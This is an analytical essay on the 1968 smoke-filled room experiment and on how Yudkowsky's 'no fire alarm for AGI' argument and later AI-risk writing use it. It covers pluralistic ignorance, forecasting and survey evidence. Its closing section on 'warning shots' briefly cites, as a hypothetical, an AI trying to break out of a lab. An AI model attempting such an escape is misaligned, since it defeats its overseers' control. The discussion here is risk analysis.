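# How AI risk writing uses the smoke-filled room experiment, and where the analogy breaks

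## The 1968 smoke study and what it measured

The smoke study is a 1968 social psychology experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Bibb Latané of Columbia University and John Darley of New York University ran it to find out whether people respond differently to a possible emergency when others are present. Three quarters of the students who sat alone went to report the smoke, while most of those who sat with others stayed in their seats.

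Writers on AI risk have since used the result. The best-known example is "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Roughly, Yudkowsky argues that people who see signs of danger from AI may, like the students, do nothing because nobody else is reacting. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what Latané and Darley measured, which is narrower than most retellings suggest.

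### The design and the counts

The murder of Kitty Genovese near her apartment in Queens, New York, in March 1964 led the two psychologists to the subject. Newspapers reported that as many as 38 people had overheard the attack and that none had intervened. Those reports were false, as the social psychology text that the college CNM publishes online explains, but they raised a good question about why witnesses fail to help. Perhaps the presence of other witnesses holds them back, rather than unusual callousness.

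Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, ran the experiment with male Columbia students invited to an interview about life at an urban university. Each student first went to a waiting room to fill in a questionnaire. Once he had finished a couple of pages, white smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall. The researchers made the smoke chemically, without burning anything, and watched the room through one-way glass. The smoke kept coming until it was hard to see across the room. If a student had not reported it within six minutes of noticing it, the researchers stopped the trial.

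The researchers varied who else was in the room. Some students sat alone. Others sat with two confederates, who worked for the researchers and posed as fellow students. The confederates glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. In the remaining trials, all three people in the room were naive participants, who didn't know the smoke was staged.

| Who was in the room | Trials | Trials with a report | Share |
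|---|---|---|---|
| One naive participant, alone | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| One naive participant and two passive confederates | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Three naive participants | 8 | 3 | 38% |

The nine students who sat through the smoke beside the confederates did not fail to see it. They coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away from their papers, and some opened a window. (The scene films well, and Gizmodo's *Watch People Try To Act Cool In A Room Filling With Smoke* features one recreation.)

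Students in groups also took longer to notice the smoke. According to CNM, students working alone noticed it after about five seconds, while in the groups more than twenty seconds passed before anyone did. Latané and Darley attributed the delay to manners, because people among strangers keep their eyes on their work instead of looking around as they would alone. But fifteen seconds is a small part of the six-minute experiment, so slow noticing cannot account for much of the gap in reporting. By four minutes, 75% of the students working alone had reported the smoke, compared with one of the groups of three (12%).

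### What three independent people would have done

Comparing 75% with 38% understates the effect on each person, because a group of three has three chances to produce a report. It is fairer to compare the 38% with the rate expected if three people each decided as if alone.

A student alone in the room failed to report the smoke with probability 0.25. If three such students decided independently, all three would fail to report with probability 0.25³, or about 0.016, so about 98% of groups would produce a report. Latané and Darley would then have expected reports from all eight of their groups, or occasionally seven, but they got reports from only three.

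The confederate trials give a second comparison. If each person in a group of three reported the smoke one time in ten, as students did when sitting with two passive confederates, at least one person would report it in 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of groups. The observed 38% is between this and the earlier figure, but much closer to 27%. A group rate of 38% corresponds to each member having about a 14% chance of reporting. Ordinary students who hadn't been told to look calm therefore seem to have discouraged one another from reporting nearly as much as the confederates did.

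Eight groups can support only tentative conclusions. A different outcome in one group would move the result by 12.5 percentage points, and the conventional 95% confidence interval around three out of eight runs from about 9% to about 76%. That excludes the 98% baseline. Even if the true solo rate were only 50%, which would lower the baseline to 88%, three or fewer of the eight groups would report the smoke only about once in 800 tries. But the sample is too small to distinguish 38% from 27%, since a true rate of 27% would still produce three or more reports over a third of the time. The 27% figure is also uncertain because it is based on a single student out of ten.

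Retellings also tend to lose the distinction between saying that each person is less likely to act in a group and saying that a group is less likely to act than one person. The first claim can be true while the second is false. The psychologist Daniel Stalder made this point when he re-examined a 1981 meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) by Latané and Steve Nida. Where bystanders could communicate only in restricted ways, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from an individual, even though being in a group made each member less likely to help. Where bystanders could communicate fully, the chance of help did not change with the size of the group.

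The smoke study appears to support both claims, since the groups' 38% reporting rate is below both 75% and 98%. It is good evidence that the presence of others inhibited each student, but only suggestive evidence for the stronger claim that three students together were worse at raising the alarm than one. If a group and a lone student had been equally likely to report the smoke, randomly reassigning the reports among the 32 trials would give the groups three or fewer about 7% of the time.

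### What the students said afterwards

Latané and Darley interviewed the participants after each trial. Most of those who had reported the smoke were not sure it meant fire. They thought it looked odd and that somebody should check.

Those who had stayed were also unsure what the smoke was, but they had all decided it was not a fire. Many thought it was steam, or vapour from the air conditioning. Some took it for imitation smog, meant to create an urban atmosphere. Two students, from different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Others guessed correctly that the smoke was part of an experiment. The lone students could have suspected this too, so the suspicion cannot by itself explain why they behaved so differently, although two people sitting calmly in the smoke might well have strengthened it.

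Almost none of the students thought that the other people in the room had influenced them, and most said they had paid the others little or no attention. The comparison between conditions is strong evidence against their accounts. The study became famous partly because the students were responding to an influence that they could not, or would not, recognize in themselves.

The interviews are imperfect evidence of what the students were thinking during the experiment. A student who had just spent six minutes in a smoky room had a motive to justify staying. He may have believed the smoke was steam at the time, or he may have settled on that explanation afterward.

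### Why company might hold people back

The bystander effect is the general finding that people are less likely to act in an emergency, or slower to act, when others are present. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, reports that the 1981 meta-analysis found it in 48 of 56 comparisons. That result does not establish the cause. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three possible causes from Latané and Darley's research: audience inhibition, social influence and diffusion of responsibility.

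Audience inhibition is the fear of embarrassment. Someone who runs for help over a leaking steam pipe looks foolish, and more so in front of witnesses. All the participants in the smoke study were young men, who may have especially wanted not to seem frightened in front of one another.

Social influence affects how a person interprets the event. Smoke from a vent is ambiguous, so he checks how others are reacting, and if they seem untroubled he concludes that it is probably nothing. When everyone does this at once, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt or worry but each takes the others' outward calm as real. Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes this as a property of groups and never of individuals, because the members must share the same mistake about one another.

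Each person knows that his own calm is partly a pose, yet he takes his neighbours' calm as real. Miller offers two explanations. People overestimate how much their faces show what they feel, so each thinks he looks more worried than the others do. And even when they can see that everyone is behaving alike, they think fear of embarrassment explains their own behaviour but not other people's. In a 1987 experiment by Miller and Cathy McFarland, participants who were confused by an assignment kept quiet for fear of looking stupid, but assumed that the others kept quiet because they understood it.

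In their 1970 book on bystanders, Latané and Darley give two reasons why bystanders act calm. They would be embarrassed to be "the first to fly off the handle", and showing concern may also commit them to a course of action before they have had time to think. So they appear calm while they decide what to do, and everyone else uses that apparent calm to help judge the situation.

Strictly speaking, only the trials with three naive participants could produce pluralistic ignorance, because the confederates were not hiding any worry. The trials with confederates show that other people's calm, even when faked, is enough to keep most students in their chairs. Such calm can also arise without anyone arranging it, as the groups of three show.

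Diffusion of responsibility, by contrast, is the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could act instead. It does not depend on misjudging the danger, since a bystander can be certain that something is wrong and still leave it to someone else. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the clearest case, a companion experiment in which students overheard a staged epileptic seizure while sitting in separate rooms, where nobody's calm face could mislead them.

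Latané and Darley favoured social influence as the explanation for the smoke results. They thought that seeing others do nothing led each student to decide the smoke was harmless and stay seated. The interviews fit this, since the students who stayed had rejected the idea of a fire and did not say they had left it to someone else to report the smoke. The smoke also threatened everyone in the room, which gave each student a selfish reason to act as well as a dutiful one. Still, the design does not isolate the cause, because the two other people in the room were a source of information, an audience, and people who could report the smoke themselves. Social influence seems likely to explain most of the effect, with the presence of an audience and the chance that someone else would report the smoke explaining some of it.

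The groups of three lacked what philosophers and game theorists call common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know this and yet believe that she alone knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

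The smoke in the waiting room was close to common knowledge, since three people could see it and see one another sitting in it, but any worry about it was private. A single remark such as "that looks like a fire" would have made the worry common knowledge, even if all three had already been thinking it. Common knowledge can also be missing when nobody is mistaken. Three people might each guess correctly that the others are uneasy and still wait, each unsure whether the others have guessed the same about him. Pluralistic ignorance, in which the guesses are wrong, is worse.

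### What a report involved

The students who stayed in the room claimed to be sure of only one thing, that there was no fire. They were right, and they came to no harm. Latané and Darley measured how people respond to an ambiguous sign of danger, and whether the presence of others changes that response. They did not measure whether people in groups judge real dangers worse than people alone, since the smoke had the same harmless cause in every trial.

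Reporting was also easy. A student only had to stand up, leave the room and find someone to tell. He did not need to know what the smoke was or how to stop it. If he was wrong, he faced a moment's awkwardness and an interrupted questionnaire. Most students who reported the smoke did so calmly, often after walking over to the vent to sniff it.

Reporting the smoke also handed the problem to whoever was in charge of the building. A student who reported it was told that the matter would be taken care of, and after that he had nothing left to do.

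## How the study became an argument about AI, 2006 to 2017

Yudkowsky used the smoke study in a book chapter he drafted in 2006, to help explain why so few people work on preventing global catastrophes, and again in a 2009 blog post about the bystander effect. Neither passage is specifically about AI, and neither mentions alarms. His 2017 fire alarm essay added both and gave a different explanation of why the students stayed in their seats.

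### Explaining why so few people act

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The chapter covers biases that might distort people's thinking about such risks. Most are errors a person can make alone, such as overconfidence. The bystander effect comes last, and he notes that it belongs to a different field, social psychology.

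In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that people sometimes asked him why, if some danger to human survival was real, more people weren't doing something about it. The question implies that the danger probably isn't real, since people would respond to a real danger and few are responding. Yudkowsky listed ten other possible reasons for inaction before he discussed bystanders. For example, nobody remembers a past human extinction, and donors may prefer charities with a better chance of visible success. He then suggested that "one possible component" was that other people were asking the same question. Like the students in the waiting room, they glance around to see whether anyone is reacting while trying to look composed.

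Yudkowsky relied for the psychology on Cialdini's *Influence*, a popular book about persuasion. Cialdini illustrates pluralistic ignorance with passers-by who can't tell whether a man lying in an alley is having a heart attack or sleeping off a night of drinking, and look to one another's calm faces for clues. Yudkowsky added that selfishness could not explain the smoke result, since the smoke threatened the students themselves.

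In this argument, the smoke study only helps explain why inaction is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If people hold back because others are holding back, inaction could be widespread whether or not the danger is real. That gives nobody a positive reason to believe in the danger. Yudkowsky did not claim that it did, and he warned in the same chapter against diagnosing opponents' psychology before finding errors in their facts. The explanation also covers only people who have noticed a possible danger and are wondering about it. In 2006 most people had never thought about AI risk, which makes them more like students who hadn't yet looked up from the questionnaire.

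He also knew how far he was stretching the evidence. He noted in the draft that no experimental literature yet existed on the psychology of existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple it), and that it should. The bystander passage is almost unchanged in the version published in 2008, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*.

### Whether knowing about the effect weakens it

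The 2009 post, *Bystander Apathy*, repeats the same figures and Cialdini passage, but Yudkowsky added that telling people about the bystander effect seems to reduce it strongly, which is unusual for a bias. He thought this might be because the correction is obvious and hard to overdo. Someone who learns that he is overconfident has to guess how far to lower his confidence, whereas a bystander who learns about the effect only has to get up and help. Yudkowsky cited no experiment for this and presented it as something he recalled offhand.

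He used the claim to argue against the cynical theory that bystanders only want to avoid blame. Learning about the effect doesn't make anyone more likely to be blamed, yet it seems to make people help. He suggested that they may take responsibility because they realize nobody else present understands what is going on. That led him to ask what would happen in a crowd where everyone had been told about the effect, but he left the question open.

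The answer probably depends on why the crowd was passive. If informed people act because they believe nobody else is informed, then informing everybody removes their reason to act, and each can again leave the job to the others. If people are passive because they misread one another's calm, informing everybody should help, especially if they all know that the others have been informed, because nobody would then take a calm face as a sign of safety. People who work on AI risk are close to being a crowd in which everybody is informed, because the smoke study appears so often in what they read.

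Yudkowsky also speculated about evolution in the post, but came to doubt most of his own speculation. Since the first person to help takes on the burden while others share the benefit, humans might have evolved to wait for someone else to act. But groups in the experiments often failed to act at all, and he reasoned that a gene for helping at once ought to spread in a population where everyone stands by. He thought it more likely that evolution never prepared people for a room of strangers. He recalled that participants who knew each other were more likely to act, and a reader replied with figures from the 1969 article that the post cites. In one experiment, 70% of pairs of friends helped, compared with 40% of pairs of strangers.

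Yudkowsky at first gave embarrassment only a small role. He wrote that nervousness about acting in public might contribute, and that he could not recall seeing shyness discussed in analyses of the bystander effect, although researchers had covered it under the name "audience inhibition". Eight years later, he made fear of looking foolish his main explanation.

### The 2017 argument, step by step

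In 2017, some people thought AGI was so far away that nobody could yet do useful work on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Yudkowsky thought useful work was already possible, and pointed to three published research agendas. He also thought that people who said "not yet" were implicitly planning to wait for some future event that would show AGI was near, and then begin. In the essay, he argues against that plan.

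1. A person who sees smoke and hesitates thinks he is unsure whether there is a fire. In fact he is afraid of looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave the building when it rings, because it makes it common knowledge that leaving is socially acceptable.
3. Every sign that AGI is near will be open to dispute until AGI actually exists.
4. So there will be no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no sign that lets people act on the danger without worrying about how they look.
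5. People who wait for one will therefore act too late, or not at all.

Yudkowsky supports the opening claim by comparing smoke with alarms. He could not remember leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. If people hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they ought to hesitate more over an alarm than over smoke coming under a door, and they don't. He compares the hesitant person to a sports fan who loudly predicts victory for the home team but backs down when someone offers a bet. The fan has mistaken the pleasure of cheering for a belief about the score, much as the person looking at the smoke has mistaken social nervousness for doubt.

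Simple arithmetic, which is not in the essay, shows how this could work and what we can learn about it from the smoke study. In this model, a person acts when *pB* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the probability he gives to a fire, *B* is the benefit of acting if the fire is real, *c* is the bother of getting up, and *s* is the embarrassment he will suffer if there is no fire. *B* is 100, *c* is 1, and the other numbers are illustrative.

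| Situation | *p* | *s* | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone with smoke | 0.20 | 5 | 20 | 5 | Acts |
| Smoke in company, more embarrassment | 0.20 | 30 | 20 | 25 | Stays |
| Alarm | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Acts |
| Smoke in company, more doubt | 0.02 | 5 | 2 | 5.9 | Stays |

The first three rows are Yudkowsky's account. Being with other people makes a mistake more embarrassing, and an alarm removes that embarrassment, so people act on an alarm even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. The last row gives a different reason for the student to stay in his chair. Company has no effect on his embarrassment, but the others' calm has persuaded him that there is probably no fire, so his doubt is genuine.

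Latané and Darley counted how many students reported the smoke, which cannot show whether those who stayed silent were embarrassed or reassured. They leaned towards reassurance, partly because of what the students said in interviews. To favour embarrassment, Yudkowsky has to discount those interviews. That is defensible, since the same students wrongly denied that the others had influenced them, but it only removes a reason to prefer Latané and Darley's explanation and adds no evidence for his.

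This leaves the behaviour of people who hear alarms, which also has other explanations. They may leave because drills and building rules have trained them to. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has since criticised this part of the essay.

### A test for hidden embarrassment

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky offers a test for readers who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but feel that this is too uncertain to justify carrying out some policy, P. He asks them to imagine that everyone else on Earth also puts the chance at 50% and agrees that it is right to carry out P at that probability. If P then feels very different to them, Yudkowsky says, their nervousness was not about AGI taking longer to arrive, because the probability is the same in both cases.

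That conclusion is reasonable, but it is narrower than the claim that the nervousness is embarrassment. In the imagined world everybody approves of P, so he no longer risks looking foolish, but their approval also assures him that P is the right response. Someone who accepted the 50% but doubted that P would do any good would feel relieved too, as would someone who thought P was useless unless many others joined in. The test can rule out doubt about timing as the source of the unease, but it leaves several other possible sources.

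It would be a better test for embarrassment if the person left everyone's opinions as they are and imagined carrying out P in secret, with no chance of anyone finding out. If he still feels uneasy, the cause is probably not the fear of looking foolish.

Both versions depend on introspection, which is awkward because the argument starts from the smoke study, where almost none of the students could identify what had influenced them. Comparing two imagined situations may well work better than asking people directly for their motives, but it still falls well short of comparing what people do in two real situations, as Latané and Darley did.

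### Why Yudkowsky expected every sign to be arguable

The essay is mostly about forecasting and barely mentions the smoke-filled room experiment. Yudkowsky begins with inventors who failed to foresee their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a fission chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

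Two stories chosen for their surprise endings can't show how often experts are surprised. Yudkowsky grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that the situation feels the same to the expert whether success is near or decades away, since in both cases the expert doesn't see how to do the thing. A couple of good examples strongly support that claim, because they show that even the person about to succeed may have no sense of being close.

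Yudkowsky had told another part of the Fermi story in the 2006 chapter. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction could be used to build nuclear weapons, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard saw what was coming and said so, and one of the best-qualified people in the world dismissed the idea. This fits the prediction that signs will be arguable, but it also shows that some people can take a danger seriously without an agreed sign. And Fermi's 90% left one chance in ten that a chain reaction was possible, which is a lot when the result could be an atomic bomb.

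Fermi changed his mind as he learned more, and by the last few months he knew how to build the reactor. Physicists outside the project did not know what he knew. Yudkowsky generalized from this that the date of an invention depends on what the people at the leading edge know, but most experts estimate it from their own knowledge, which is average for the field. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and Yudkowsky gave a significant probability to AGI arriving in a similar way, with little for outsiders to see beforehand.

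Even people at the leading edge may get no warning from their daily work. Researchers who thought AGI was distant often pointed out how laborious it was to make existing systems do anything. But the tools kept improving. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years. Companies don't pay their best engineers to do what a student can do in a week, so those engineers will always be working on something hard. Their work will feel difficult until AGI arrives, so a change in that feeling can't serve as the alarm. Yudkowsky compared the researchers' complaint to Ernest Rutherford's remark in 1933 that energy from splitting atoms was "moonshine". At the time, physicists had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with particles.

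He also doubted that confident forecasts of a distant AGI came from any real model of progress. At one conference, most members of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident could not happen within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other suggested Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panellist did not expect 80% or 90% within two years. An unexpected breakthrough came a few months later, though it did not reach 80%.

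The silence is suggestive, but the question was harder than it sounds. Anyone can be sure that no athlete will run a mile in one minute next year, but few people could name the slowest time that they are very confident no one will beat. Similarly, a researcher can be confident that AGI is not imminent without knowing exactly how far progress will get. Yudkowsky replies, fairly, that people who can rule something out for decades should have at least a few two-year predictions ready, even if they are cautious. The panellists may also have kept quiet because Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was present. Yudkowsky jokes that they all knew Hassabis would have his company do whatever they named.

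Katja Grace and colleagues provided a larger sample in a 2017 survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *task*. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first within 121 years and of the second within 44. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers could not estimate this and were producing numbers with some sense of which answers were socially desirable.

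The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Researchers who got the question about occupations first gave dates for four particular jobs, and then for a job they expected machines to take over especially late. They then gave a date for all occupations, which had to be later still to be consistent. This could account for much of the 77-year gap even if the researchers had no wish to please. But if a few preliminary questions can move a forecast by decades, the forecast isn't worth much, and it could hardly be the basis for general agreement that the time to act has come.

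Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that any achievement would be impressive enough to settle the argument, because the first impressive tasks a machine manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some people once expected that a computer would need real progress towards AGI to win the world chess championship. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques that were of little use for anything else, and the main lesson was that chess is easier than it looks. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general. But others could say that Go had turned out to be easy too, and he couldn't prove them wrong without observing a thousand Earths to see how often AGI followed within ten years of a computer's victory at Go.

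Several prominent researchers had already said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling so difficult, or when an AI's intelligence really impressed them in conversation. Yudkowsky thought that most people in the field would not meet the first two conditions even shortly before the end, and that an AI able to meet the third would already be AGI. He also described how researchers would probably talk as AGI approached, and those predictions have had a mixed record since 2017.

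Even careful researchers could have no warning that AGI is close, because their forecasts might stay the same until it arrives. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, the expected wait is twenty rolls, and that is still the correct answer just before the 1 appears. Forecasts of AGI could behave like this if each breakthrough left researchers as unsure as before about how many more they needed. The die is an extreme case, since some breakthroughs surely do give researchers some information about how many remain.

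### Which claims need the smoke study

The prediction that there will be no fire alarm for AGI would be just as strong if Latané and Darley had found the opposite, with every group of three promptly reporting the smoke. Wilbur Wright would still have been wrong about flight, the two survey questions would still have produced answers 77 years apart, and people could still argue about what AlphaGo meant.

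If the smoke study had shown that people were willing to act on ambiguous signs in front of others, the claim "Your doubt is really embarrassment" would be hard to defend. The study is the only experiment Yudkowsky describes in support of this claim, although he mentions other research like it. It supports the claim only in part, because it shows that other people's presence changes what a person does about smoke, but not how much of the change is due to embarrassment.

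The conclusion about waiting depends on the smoke study for only some of the people who are waiting. Those who have deliberately decided to do nothing until the evidence is clear will be too late if it never becomes clear, whatever their psychology. Others already find the evidence fairly persuasive but hold back because acting on it feels strange. The study is relevant to them because it suggests that the strangeness comes from the people around them and that more evidence may not remove it.

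Yudkowsky's own account of alarms exposes a weakness in the prediction that there will be no alarm. He says a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, but works because everyone understands that people leave when it rings. So even if the signs of AGI are debatable, people could agree in advance that a particular result will be the signal to act. Yudkowsky answers that nobody had proposed such a signal and argued convincingly for how much time it would leave and which projects should wait for it, and that the next person to try would propose something completely different. He may be right, but this is a prediction about whether people can reach an agreement, and the stories about Wright and Fermi have little bearing on that.

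Yudkowsky also argues that a clear sign might not help much, because of what he calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers stored as plain text. If thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, he does not expect the country to respond well, because a country that could respond well would not have set up such a system. Similarly, he thinks people who say foolish things about AGI when it seems thirty years away will probably still be saying them when it seems five years away.

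The law of continued failure fits badly with the story of the waiting room. The students had one problem, the company of other calm people, and Yudkowsky believes an alarm would have solved it immediately. Under the law, people and institutions have many problems at once, and no single signal will fix them. If the same is true of AI, the missing alarm matters less than the essay's title suggests. The evidence for the law is also informal. Besides the password example, Yudkowsky draws on the early fundraising of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation where he works. People who had given one year tended to give the next, while people who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later.

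One argument in the essay, which Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, depends on neither the experiment nor the prediction of no alarm. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Anyone who proposed to wait would have to produce a schedule showing what should be done and when. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that people who really do intend to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they can devise, and then publish it. He wants them to publish because embarrassment, which he also blames for inaction, would discourage a plan that had obviously taken five minutes.

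### How accurately Yudkowsky describes the study

The percentages for the smoke study are correct in all three retellings, though Yudkowsky changes some details of the experiment. In 2017 he added a caution about the replication crisis, in which many well-known psychology findings have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. He had read a number of replications and variations of the smoke study and expected its result to hold up.

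| Detail | Latané and Darley's 1968 paper | Chapter and 2009 post | 2017 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the smoke came from | A small vent in the wall | Under a door | Under a door |
| The lone students and the confederates | Two conditions of the same experiment | Two conditions of the same experiment | "Subsequent manipulations" |
| Who coughed | Students sitting with confederates | No mention of coughing | Groups of three naive participants |

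The detail of the door probably comes from Cialdini, whose book also describes smoke seeping from under a door. Yudkowsky quotes the book in both the chapter and the post. For the experiment, he cites a 1969 article by Latané and Darley in *American Scientist* rather than their original report in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The door remains in a later book version of *Bystander Apathy*.

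The change from a vent to a door matters most. Smoke from under a door suggests a fire in the next room, whereas white vapour from a vent could easily be steam, as many of the students who stayed had supposed. A reader who pictures the door will find it harder to believe that the students sincerely thought there was no fire, and easier to believe that they suspected one but were too embarrassed to get up. The mistake therefore favours Yudkowsky's interpretation over the one that Latané and Darley preferred. It also helps his comparison with alarms, because it makes the smoke stronger evidence of fire.

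The phrase "subsequent manipulations" makes a single experiment of 42 trials sound like a series in which later work confirmed earlier work. The lone students were the baseline, needed to show that three reports from eight groups was a low number. Latané and Darley describe coughing by students who sat with confederates, and the confederates were not hiding any worry of their own. The groups of three breathed the same smoke and may well have coughed too, but moving the description to them gives the impression of three people choking together while each pretends to the others that nothing is wrong.

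The chapter also overstates what the companion experiment shows about groups. In that experiment, students overheard a staged seizure. Yudkowsky writes that a single bystander helped 85% of the time and five bystanders 31% of the time, and he presents this as part of the evidence that larger groups are less likely to act even collectively. Cialdini describes the result in much the same way. But each session had only one real participant, and the other voices were recordings. The 31% is the share of individual participants who went for help during the seizure while believing that four other people could hear it. If five real people had each helped with that probability, independently of one another, the victim would have received help in 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of cases, almost the same as for a lone bystander. The experiment shows that each person was less likely to help, not that groups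 as a whole were. The chapter's only remaining evidence for the claim about groups is the eight groups of three in the smoke study.

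## Later uses of the study and the fire alarm image

Later writers on AI risk have borrowed different parts of the 2017 essay. Some use the bystander effect to explain why AI researchers are slow to act. Others apply the phrase "fire alarm" to any striking advance in AI, or to incidents that might shock people into action. Academic researchers have extended the list of biases in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter.

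### The bystander effect among AI researchers

In April 2023, about a month after the release of GPT-4, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (machine learning) to explain why the field did so little about a danger that many of its members acknowledged. In a mid-2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences, 48% put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-term effect, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Bensinger thought they did not act in public as if they believed this.

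One of his four partial explanations is that researchers are waiting for a fire alarm. He says the bystander effect "still seems powerful here" and that people look vaguely calm while they wait for someone else to speak. He therefore thinks one person who speaks plainly can sometimes lead others who were quietly worried to speak too.

In 2006, Yudkowsky lacked evidence of the private worry that pluralistic ignorance requires alongside public calm. The survey provides some, but it is shaky. A reader of Bensinger's post objected that only about 17% of the researchers contacted had responded, and that a number given in a survey may not reflect any real belief. According to this reader, many researchers distrust abstract arguments that come without direct data, so they don't seriously consider extinction. If that is right, they are not hiding any worry and are more like the students who had decided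 that the smoke was steam.

The survey also creates a difficulty for Bensinger's explanation. Once its results were public, any researcher could learn that about half of the respondents shared the concern. Misreading their colleagues' calm cannot fully explain why researchers who knew this still kept quiet. They may have doubted that their colleagues had also seen the survey, or they may have had another reason to keep quiet.

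Bensinger doesn't describe the smoke study, though he links to Yudkowsky's 2009 post about the bystander effect. He repeats Yudkowsky's mistake about where the smoke came from when he refers to "smoke under the door". Grace (2021), who retells the study to question Yudkowsky's account of alarms, correctly says the smoke came from a vent. Bensinger also says that when everyone waits, "no one ends up acting at all", which is stronger than the result, since three of the eight groups of students reported the smoke.

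Bensinger could still expect a good deal of inaction without the bystander effect, because his other three explanations don't depend on it. He argues that researchers confuse a modest forecast with a cautious decision, assume AGI will resemble the systems they already know, and think about extinction too abstractly to feel how serious it is.

He still accepted the 2017 essay's claims that AGI was hard to predict and that no known event would serve as an agreed trigger for action. But he hoped Yudkowsky had been wrong to expect that worrying aloud would remain socially risky until AGI arrived, because the field seemed to be starting to take the subject seriously.

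### Striking advances as fire alarms

AISafety.info, a website written by specialists and volunteers, opens *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* by defining the term as an event signalling that AGI may be imminent, without mentioning social psychology. The entry, which dates from mid-2024 or later, then explains Yudkowsky's original meaning and notes that later uses have sometimes left the psychology out.

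Its example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some people thought the release had some of the characteristics of a fire alarm, because it made the public more aware of what AI could do and was followed by a significant increase in attention to AI safety. ChatGPT clearly was a fire alarm in the looser sense of the term. It was one in Yudkowsky's sense only if it made people who were already worried feel free to say so. That could explain the increase in attention, but so could many people noticing AI for the first time or changing their minds about how fast it was improving. Five months after the release, Bensinger still thought social pressure was inhibiting action.

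Whether Yudkowsky was right depends on what counts as a fire alarm. If any striking advance counts, "there's no fire alarm for AGI" means that nothing striking will happen before AGI, which was already false in 2017. But he expected plenty of impressive advances, and expected people to argue about what each one meant.

AISafety.info keeps this distinction in its hypothetical example. It says a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm *if* people widely agreed that an AI able to win one would soon be capable of general human-level reasoning. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system came within one point of gold, and AISafety.info remarked that there was no consensus that one more point would mean AGI was imminent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, but people had not agreed beforehand on what that would show. AI had also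 reached earlier milestones without such agreement, including in chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might prompt action. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a lab. A fire alarm, by contrast, is about what AI can do, and typically involves no damage or misbehaviour.

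A warning shot is also supposed to work differently from a fire alarm. It gives people new evidence of danger or frightens them enough to act on the evidence they had, whereas a fire alarm can get people to act even if they have learned nothing new about the danger.

| | Fire alarm (Yudkowsky's sense) | Warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| Typical event | An AI passes an agreed test of ability | An AI causes harm, or nearly does |
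| Intended effect | Everyone knows that acting is now acceptable | People become convinced or frightened |
| Needed beforehand | Agreement about what the sign means | A policy ready to adopt |
| Likely way to fail | People dispute the sign | People blame something else, or get used to it |

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists what a successful warning shot would need. The event has to be likely to happen, and to happen while there is still time to respond. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to turn them against further AI development. Somebody also needs to have a suitable policy ready.

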